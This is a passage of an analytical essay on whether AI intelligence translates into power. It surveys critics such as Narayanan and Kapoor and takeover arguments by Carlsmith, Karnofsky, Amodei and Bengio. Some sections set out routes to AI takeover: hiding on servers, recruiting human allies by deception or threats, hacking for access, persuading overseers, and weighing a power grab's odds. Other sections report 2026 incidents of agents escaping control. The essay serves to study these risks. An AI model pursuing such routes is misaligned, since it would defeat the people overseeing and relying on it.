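In 2008, Robin Hanson asked how Yudkowsky's measure of optimization differed from wealth and power. He made an earlier version of the objection in a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". He imagines someone who discovers the basics of a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organized, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, this person is so much better at everything that they can win any election or build an army to conquer anyone who resists. It would then seem very important that the first person to discover betterness be nice.

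Hanson mocks the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI good at improving its own intelligence would also get better at making those improvements, and within days or weeks could do almost anything. He argues that people who expect this use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. When we call a machine, a company or a nation intelligent, he says, we mean it has many useful abilities, and there is generally no quick way to improve them all together. He allows an exception for removing a handicap. If someone is too drugged to think, getting rid of the drug improves nearly everything at once.

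Patel objects to counting an office or a following as part of someone's intelligence, while Hanson objects to treating many separate abilities as one thing that a single discovery could improve. Hanson's claim about broad improvement looks weaker now than it did in 2011, since developers have improved language models at translation, programming and much else together by training them on more data with more computing power, without a grand theory of intelligence. This progress doesn't weaken his separate doubt that one project could suddenly get far ahead of all the others, because rivals can use the same methods.

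The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), separates two things that the broad definition combines: cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve goals. He was answering the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He points out that a competent head on a body with no arms or legs could think of useful tools but would not escape from a lion. In his view, the ability to achieve goals comes from a large set of tools, including hands, vocal cords, culture and machines. The brain is a necessary tool in this set, but it is insufficient for nearly all human purposes.

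Vinding also doubts that cognitive ability is a single quantity. John von Neumann was a mathematical genius who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately, and Vinding thinks that putting him in charge would have been a poor way to take over the world. He suggests examining Putin's or Trump's brain instead, if it was mainly their brains that got them into power. He accepts that IQ differences matter in many contexts, but compares a single measure of intelligence to a country's GDP, which predicts a lot and depends on countless things. We don't expect a country's GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) argues that whether intelligence can explode is basically the question of whether the economy can. He acknowledges that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt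 that it will do so again.

*Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* offers a good reply to this view. Even if tools are not intelligence, they increase the advantage of being more intelligent than the competition, so a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding answers that better technology also makes everyone else more capable and gives the AI more to master before it could take over. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how easily a newcomer can use other people's tools. An AI system can use a factory that runs on software much more easily than one full of hand-operated machines.

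Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, responds to the idea that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees, which is similar to the lion comparison made by Patel's reader. He argues that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans in understanding and technology is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which can't happen again. If he is right, a system could be far more intelligent than people without gaining an advantage over them comparable to the one people have over chimpanzees.

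*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws much the same distinction as Vinding, using the word "techne" for a general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved greatly. This is good evidence that people can become much more powerful without becoming more intelligent, but weaker evidence about what would happen if intelligence increased, since there is no historical example of a large increase.

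In 2025, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the stronger charge that writing on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any cognitive work a person can) assumes omnipotence. The charge is fair against anyone who describes a system only as "vastly more intelligent than us" and then assumes it can do whatever their scenario requires. If "intelligent" meant able to achieve any goal from any starting position, an intelligent system would be omnipotent by definition, and there would be no need to argue that it would be powerful.

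This view does not fit the whole literature. Carlsmith argues separately for the step from intelligence to power, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe specific methods by which a system could gain resources. A critic can dispute whether those methods would work, but that is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle.

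## The view that power lies outside the system and can be withheld

Patel, Hanson and Vinding object to how other people use the word "intelligence", while Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor prefer to talk about power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI's effects on the world depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop those capabilities from turning into power, and that policy should aim to do so. Narayanan was the guest on *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Klein introduced the interview by asking whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or close enough to earlier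 revolutionary technologies that we have a road map for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. The prediction needs more support than the prescription. People may be able to keep an AI system from gaining power and still fail to do so, because companies, armies and governments are under pressure to give their systems more access. The events of 2026 are stronger evidence against the claim that people will withhold power than against the claim that they can.

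### Power through tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one scale. They therefore reject the picture, common in writing on superintelligence, of a line that runs from simpler animals through humans to AI systems far beyond them. They ask instead what has made humans powerful and, like Vinding, conclude that it is tools.

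On this view AI is another tool. Comparing it with an unaided person is misleading, like comparing an excavator with someone digging by hand, because in practice people will have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) answers the point that intelligence has no single scale by citing a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, and it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but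 a jumbo jet clearly is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. The reply succeeds because a system could be far ahead of people in nearly every kind of cognitive work even if nobody could combine those kinds into one number.

The comparison between AI and people who use AI is harder to dismiss. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this comparison settles the question by definition, because if we always count the human and the AI together, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human. The post recalls that Garry Kasparov, who lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, promoted teams of one human and one computer and argued until at least 2017 that they could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the post, the human in such a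 team had become useless by about 2013.

A grandmaster who copies a chess engine's moves still decides whether to play and against whom, so we can reasonably say the engine has made the grandmaster more powerful. But suppose a manager approves every order the company's purchasing model proposes, because the orders are usually good and too complicated to check. As long as the model buys what the company wants, we can add its abilities to the company's. If it started favoring one supplier for reasons unrelated to the company's interests, the manager would probably approve those orders too. Their combined abilities don't tell us which of them is deciding what to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore depends on people actually directing the AI they use, which no definition of intelligence can guarantee.

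In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that a human on a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to the machine's speed, and think few real-world tasks are like chess. In many areas, they argue, trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because the world is partly random. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

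*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats both predictions as already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median public forecaster, were about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters and would catch up by mid-2027 if the trend continued. Catching up would not refute the prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than well-equipped teams, though the prediction would then be close to failing. On persuasion, the post cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personalized arguments, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates, but winning a debate is easier than getting people to harm their own interests. The post also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind but involve no comparison with trained human persuaders.

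Its best counterexample comes from biology. Human accuracy at predicting protein structures had leveled off at about 40 percent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Until then, someone could easily have mistaken the limit of human methods for a limit set by the problem itself.

The prediction about persuasion matters more for power than the other one, because a persuasive system might talk people into giving it more access. Stix and colleagues raised this danger.

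### From invention to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their thesis that September as a claim about causes. A long chain of events separates an increase in AI's capabilities from its impact on society, and people can intervene at many points along the way. They divide the chain into four stages, which in a purchasing department might look like this:

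- **Invention:** researchers develop a model that can read contracts and compare offers.
- **Innovation:** a software company builds the model into a product reliable enough to place orders.
- **Early adoption:** buyers try the product and learn which of its recommendations to trust.
- **Adaptation:** the company rewrites its spending rules and its employees' duties, and courts or lawmakers settle who pays for a bad order.

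Narayanan explained in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, that every stage has its own speed limits. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, products that do well in tests turn out to be unreliable, and people take time to change their habits. Organizations and laws can take even longer. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

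Narayanan uses radiology as an example of a capability that did not lead to the expected result. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters instead expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case a system could match people at every listed task without taking over the job.

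Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes can cause serious harm. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

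Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on the other side of the debate and co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote an essay in 2021 predicting what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly not even in the right direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. This is only one forecast, but it suggests that someone can know roughly what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about its effects.

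Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that we need to worry less about how fast developers improve it. They describe their thesis as so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. A model that nobody uses and that can't reach anything will, almost by definition, have little effect. The substantive claim is that people will control the later stages of the chain and have time to use that control.

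### Limits that self-improvement would not remove

Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions and people's habits. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a system could not remove these limits just by improving its own technical design, so they say little about recursive self-improvement, the process behind the intelligence explosion that Hanson mocked. This surprised Scott Alexander, an *AI 2027* author who wrote a reply to their essay, because he considers self-improvement one of the main points of disagreement.

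The inference is correct if "just" is read strictly. Suppose the purchasing model rewrote itself until it reasoned ten times as well. Its spending limit would stay the same, because the limit is set in the bank's records and the company's rules. But the model might now save so much money that the directors chose to raise the limit. It might also persuade a careless manager to raise it, or find a flaw in the bank's software. Self-improvement would make it easier for the model to get the limit raised or to bypass it.

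The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about institutions. A lab with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Besides, the slow stages of the chain hardly apply inside AI labs, which face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models. If the largest gains come from AI research, the slowness of hospitals and factories will do little to delay them. The journalist Derek Thompson draws another contrast with earlier technologies, noting that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

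Some limits that seem to come from the outside world may come partly from the AI system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how the real world slows AI down. The AI Futures Project points out that human teenagers learn to drive on the same roads in a few months of irregular practice. Much of the two decades spent developing self-driving cars therefore reflects how much data the systems needed, and better AI could need less. This argument is strong for driving but weaker where the waiting time doesn't depend on the learner, as in a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

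In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about all of it. The footnote fits awkwardly with their treatment of self-improvement as a side issue. If external limits would hold regardless, recursive self-improvement should make little difference to the thesis.

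### Whether deployers will withhold access

If power comes from outside the system, someone has to decide whether to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to be careful out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Regulators restrict the riskiest uses, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In 2025 they thought the race between the United States and China was mostly a race to develop models, and they saw no similar rush to adopt AI haphazardly.

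The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor can paste a treatment plan into ChatGPT without any of this. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two sides thus disagree widely even about current use. In either case the doctor still signs the prescription, so the chatbot has influence but no authority, though the hospital may never have had a chance to refuse it that influence.

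Some cases also count against the argument that errors are bad for business. The AI Futures Project recalls that X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

The group's own scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI labs, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and US Defense Department contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These figures suggest that some of the institutions with the most power to delegate were already adopting AI rather than spreading adoption over decades, though they don't show how much any system was allowed to decide.

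*AI is Not Normal Technology* explains that competition might push deployers to grant access they would otherwise withhold, because a lab that accepts more errors may move faster than its rivals. Concern about safety can add to this pressure, since people have a reason to hurry if they believe that catastrophe is likely unless a careful lab reaches superintelligence first. The post adds that the Pentagon requested unrestricted access to Anthropic's frontier model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons. A single error, if bad enough, would make a model dangerous.

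Self-interest protects against harms that the deployer pays for. A company will soon take away the budget of a purchasing model that wastes its money, but it may raise the budget of one that profitably deceives suppliers. Similarly, a lab whose model damages strangers' computers may bear only a little of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere in their essay that if a human has to approve every AI decision, either the human will start approving decisions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor will win. They take this as a reason to find other kinds of oversight, but critics can fairly take it as evidence that competition erodes limits on access.

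theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will come to do everything a human can do, only better. The pseudonymous blogger includes managing other AIs, which would undercut the expectation that people will find work controlling them. This matters a great deal for jobs, but it doesn't settle who will have power, since holding office still depends on other people's consent. Superior ability would, however, make refusing more expensive, and people might hand over the work a little at a time.

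Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan argued that many proposed defenses against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and leave society less resilient. The original essay favors resilience, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. Wider availability makes it harder to withhold power from AI systems, since each new deployer might give a system too much access. Narayanan answers that trying to restrict AI to a few holders makes the shock more sudden when restriction fails. This is persuasive for harms that societies can absorb and learn from, but less so for engineered pathogens, the example that *AI is Not Normal Technology* emphasizes, where one misuse might be catastrophic.

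In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reported many areas of agreement with the *AI 2027* team and said the two camps were working on a joint statement, an effort organized by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They thought it more important to find policies that both sides could support for different reasons, and warned that even relatively easy policies would be a huge challenge in practice.

### What changed in 2026

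In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control in several incidents. In the most prominent, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with a long essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they corrected several of their earlier views. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, before widespread deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

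The first correction affects the central claim of the 2025 thesis, that risk lies in deployment. An agent that gets onto the internet during a test skips the slow stages of the chain, because it can do damage before customers learn to use it or legislatures change the law. The thesis could survive with a small but important change: risk begins when a system gets access to the world, whether or not anyone has released it as a product. The speed of development then matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, because each new model brings another round of testing.

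The second correction concerns Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of how companies would behave. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI could have withheld the access but failed to, which is evidence against that prediction even though it supports their claim that power can be withheld.

They have also become more cautious about how long people will be able to control AI. In the 2025 guide they wrote that people could do this without first solving alignment (getting a system to have the right goals), and that it didn't seem particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. In 2026 they wrote that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that people will manage it as agents improve only with enough investment. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can be done. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for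 what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. Liability would help with the weakness in the business argument, because a lab would have to pay for more of the damage its models did to strangers.

Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify specific risks and defend against each one, and they now regard cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously. But hacking is an especially difficult case for their account of power. Most capabilities are useless without access, whereas hacking is a way to get access. A system that hacks well enough can take some of what its deployer withheld.

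They think the incidents support another of their claims, the continuity hypothesis. Rogue behavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was relatively small. This is real evidence against the fear that the first warning would be a catastrophe. But incidents become public only if somebody discovers them, so the known cases tend to involve agents that hid badly, and we can't infer from them how many others hid well.

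## Takeover arguments that do not need a superior mind

Narayanan and Kapoor aim much of their criticism at the idea of a single AI far beyond human intelligence. Several arguments for taking AI takeover seriously don't assume such an AI. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at certain tasks. Another requires only systems no more capable than a person working from home, provided there are enough of them. Proponents of these arguments can't appeal to overwhelming intelligence, so they have to explain in more detail where an AI system's power would come from.

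### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report breaks the case into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
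| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
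| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Advanced capability, in the first premise, again means beating the best humans at tasks that grant power today. This requires less than superintelligence, since a system could beat the best humans at hacking and engineering and still be very bad at diplomacy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, based on a model of the world, to reach an objective. AlphaGo does this when it plays Go, but a program that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own.

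AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, however, because it models only the game of Go. A system with this awareness could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. None of the three properties requires access. Carlsmith explicitly allows that a system which can only answer questions may count as an agent, so even the laptop model with no network connection could have all three.

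On the second premise, he expects planning and awareness to be useful for many tasks people want done. He gives a 20 percent chance that collections of specialized systems will do those tasks without planning or awareness.

Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. But a deployer only needs the system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and can partly control what those are, so he gives the third premise a probability no higher than 40 percent. The dangerous systems are very useful and behave well in tests. He doesn't expect companies to release systems that misbehave openly, because nobody would buy them.

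He illustrates the pull of usefulness with an imaginary breed of chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in exchange for food and entertainment. Then a pandemic starts and the chimps can design a vaccine, or a candidate learns that they can help win a Senate race. People find it harder and harder not to use them, and being used gives the chimps access and influence outside the laboratory without their having to break out.

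The fourth premise involves damage of about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith had little direct evidence for it. Two years later, Rose Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, still found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Carlsmith expected smaller failures first, such as systems that lie or break out of test environments, and hoped that people would respond to these "warning shots". The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are close to what he described. But he also said that warnings might not be enough, because a developer who penalizes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect, and more capable systems will be better at judging what they can get away with.

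The argument gets from capability to power mainly through the fifth premise. The sixth concerns disempowerment that people did not choose. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but he wants people to decide that for themselves.

### What "advanced capability" takes for granted

Carlsmith defines intelligence without reference to power and treats seeking power and gaining it as separate premises, but he includes power in his definition of advanced capability.

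This definition lets him avoid the dispute over whether intelligence has a single scale, and it allows for a system that is brilliant in some areas and poor in others. It also picks out the right systems to worry about, because a program that beats everyone at hacking might threaten governments, while one that beats everyone at chess does not.

The definition assumes that power goes to whoever does the task. In practice it often goes to someone else. A salaried chemist who discovers a profitable drug may get a bonus, while the company gets the patent. An AI model that discovered the drug would get neither. Generals gain power from strategy because soldiers obey them. An AI that gave better strategic advice would make the general more powerful, unless the soldiers started taking orders from the AI.

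None of this refutes the argument, because Carlsmith deliberately includes systems that might pose little threat even collectively, and leaves the question of whether they would succeed to premise 5. But readers who assume that a system with "advanced capability" is already powerful will probably give premise 5 too high a probability. That premise has to account for the whole step from doing valuable work for other people to controlling what the work produces.

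### The 5 percent and later figures

Carlsmith called his estimate unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

Splitting a risk into many steps can also distort the total. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the breakdown may bias estimates downward, because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe when people need to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith had regrouped his argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, since he chose the numbers to be consistent. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that.

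In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. In November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That claim has no 2070 deadline and is not tied to the six premises, so it is not a simple update of the earlier figure.

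Carlsmith invites readers to use their own probabilities. Companies now sell agents that plan and act, and someone who thinks this settles the first two premises can set both to 100 percent. Multiplying his original values for the other four then gives 9.9 percent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether AI systems will seek power and whether they will get it.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that his earlier treatment of the idea that power is useful for most goals was too vague. An AI could see some use in power and still have better options. It would have to compare its best attempt to seize power with its best alternative, considering the chance of success, what it would gain, what it would have to do along the way and what would happen if it failed.

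Suppose the purchasing model values continuing its job at 60, taking over the company's accounts at 100 and getting caught at 0. An attempt would make sense only if its chance of success were above 60 percent. If the model also disliked fraud enough to take 20 off the value of either outcome of an attempt, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. The company could therefore make fraud harder or train the model to dislike it more, and neither measure would have to work perfectly. Carlsmith calls these option control and motivation control, and notes that societies use both against crime.

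The choice is much simpler for an AI that could take over easily by many routes. It would run little risk of failure and could avoid any route it disliked. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk concentrated on AIs with this decisive strategic advantage and so neglected the harder calculation that weaker AIs would face. He is also unsure how much advantage a superintelligent system would have over many fast copies of an AI only somewhat better than humans.

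### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that such copies need not be better than humans to defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and asks whether they would win if they tried. He assumes that they work together and that each can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

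It takes far more computing to train an AI system than to run it, and once training is over the same hardware can run copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, using the human brain as a guide. He picks values that fit such AI arriving around 2036:

- Training the system takes about 10^30 computing operations.
- Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
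- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

If the training took a year, the developer could then run about 300 million copies for a year on the same machines. Karnofsky puts this at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the size of the world's working-age population. The same hardware could instead run 30 million copies at ten times the speed, if the software allowed it.

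The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Cotra's central assumptions would give an even larger number. But if training took 10,000 times less computing while the computing needed to run each copy stayed the same, the calculation would give only about 32,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large company. A developer may own much more hardware than it uses for one training run, though, and so could run more copies. Either population could also grow quickly. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have.

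The obvious reply is that people could turn off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, and he describes what they would need in order to survive and win:

- They need servers that people can't easily find or shut down. They might rent these through a front, or hide on a company's machines while its managers think they are doing the company's work.
- They need human allies to hold property and sign contracts, whom they could recruit with threats, deception or promises of good treatment later.
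- They need money, perhaps from trading or inventions.
- They need robots, factories and weapons, or the ability to take over other people's by hacking.
- They need a way to coordinate, and enough patience to avoid isolated rebellions that would alert everyone.

The argument separates intelligence from power. Each copy is only as intelligent as a person, so all the additional power has to come from numbers and from the items on this list. Some of the items depend on each other, since a hidden server costs money and earning money takes an account or an ally. Any ally might also go to the police. The plan is therefore weakest at the start, when the copies still run on machines that someone else controls. But people may give the copies much of what they need. By default, Karnofsky expects companies to deploy huge numbers of AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly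 including systems that operate robots and military drones.

He thinks keeping the number of copies low would not remove the danger, because anyone who could get enough computing power could create many more. He quotes Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," where the spark might be a single system that found enough security holes.

The assumption that the AI systems work together matters more than their exact number. If they do, many companies and governments having their own AI would help little, because those systems would side with the other AI systems. But 300 million copies working for competing customers would be more like 300 million employees than an army. Karnofsky shows that limiting AI systems to human-level ability would not protect people much if the systems united, but he leaves open how likely they are to unite.

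### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a scenario that combines large numbers with superior ability. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The copies absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down. They can work separately or together, for weeks at a time.

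Amodei asks what a national security adviser would make of 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world, each able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Together they would do 500 million years' worth of human thinking each year, which is not far from Karnofsky's 300 million. The two scenarios differ more in the quality of the thinking, because Karnofsky's copies could do a great deal of ordinary skilled work, while Amodei's geniuses might also solve problems that no number of ordinary workers could.

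Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. But he defines it as having more than intelligence. Each copy has internet access and everything else a remote worker has, and it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Carlsmith's chimpanzees move gradually from having abilities to having access, while Amodei's scenario begins with both in place.

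The word "country" also implies territory, a government, usually an army, and a right to run its own affairs that other countries recognize. A data center stands on land governed by someone else, and its owner can cut off the electricity. The comparison is a good warning about how much thinking the copies could do, but a weaker guide to their starting position. Amodei does answer the narrower objection that the geniuses have no bodies. Much like Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that they could control robots and work through people.

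Amodei thinks the key uncertainty is whether the models would choose to take over. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking, and says those who make it mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing a single goal. He still thinks the risk is real, because some of the strange behavior that training produces could be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it was playing a video game whose aim was to defeat all the other players. Such a model could do enormous harm without first reasoning that power would be useful, so Amodei's worry doesn't depend on the usefulness of power the way Carlsmith's does.

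Karnofsky also doubts that well-behaved AI systems could reliably keep the others in check. Developers use similar training methods, and most systems may derive from a few base models, so many of them could have the same flaw. This makes his assumption of a united AI population somewhat less far-fetched, although systems with the same flaw wouldn't necessarily coordinate.

### Bengio's three pillars

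In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues list three things an AI system must have before people could lose control of it in the ways these researchers fear. It needs intelligence, which they describe as knowledge and the ability to reason with it; goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others; and affordances, the actions open to it. The list does not include power, and each of the three comes in degrees. They expect that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

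Their example of a mind without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't move or speak. Real patients may still be able to communicate. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the condition, dictated a book by blinking one eye to someone who wrote down the letters. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that an AI shut inside an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who talk to it, and that internet access gives it far more room to act. Removing an AI's affordances therefore works only if people are careful about acting on what it tells them.

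Limiting intelligence means building narrow systems, such as one that only drives a car. Bengio and colleagues think these could be safe enough if their abilities are sufficiently limited, though several narrow systems might collude. Limiting intelligence also means giving up much of what people want from advanced AI.

They prefer to take away goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Unlike a chess program, which is built to win, a program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no reason to favor one outcome over another. The system's only actions would be its answers, so the design also restricts affordances. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), on which Bengio also worked, gives a formal argument that such a system could honestly predict what agents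 will do without becoming an agent itself.

Even if designers build a predictor without goals or the means to act, other people can add them. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, has another program carry out each answer and reports the results back. The user supplies the goal and the other program supplies the means, so together with the predictor they form an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Someone could also ask the predictor to design a weapon. The three conditions therefore have to be checked for the whole arrangement of people and software, which may meet all three even if no single part does.

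Bengio and colleagues would guard against this with another copy of the Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that an answer or action will cause harm and block it if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. They also want to use this safeguard on AI agents made by others. The safeguard system would have no goals, yet it would hold a veto much like the one the ministry gave its model.

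## The view that power can be handed over without being sought

The safeguard that Bengio and colleagues propose would hold a veto only because people gave it one. People could hand over many of the decisions that run an economy or a government to AI systems in the same way, one at a time and for sensible reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known argument that this could end badly. The argument requires only that AI become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of the jobs that keep society running, not that any AI system be more intelligent than people or want power.

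### Why institutions serve people

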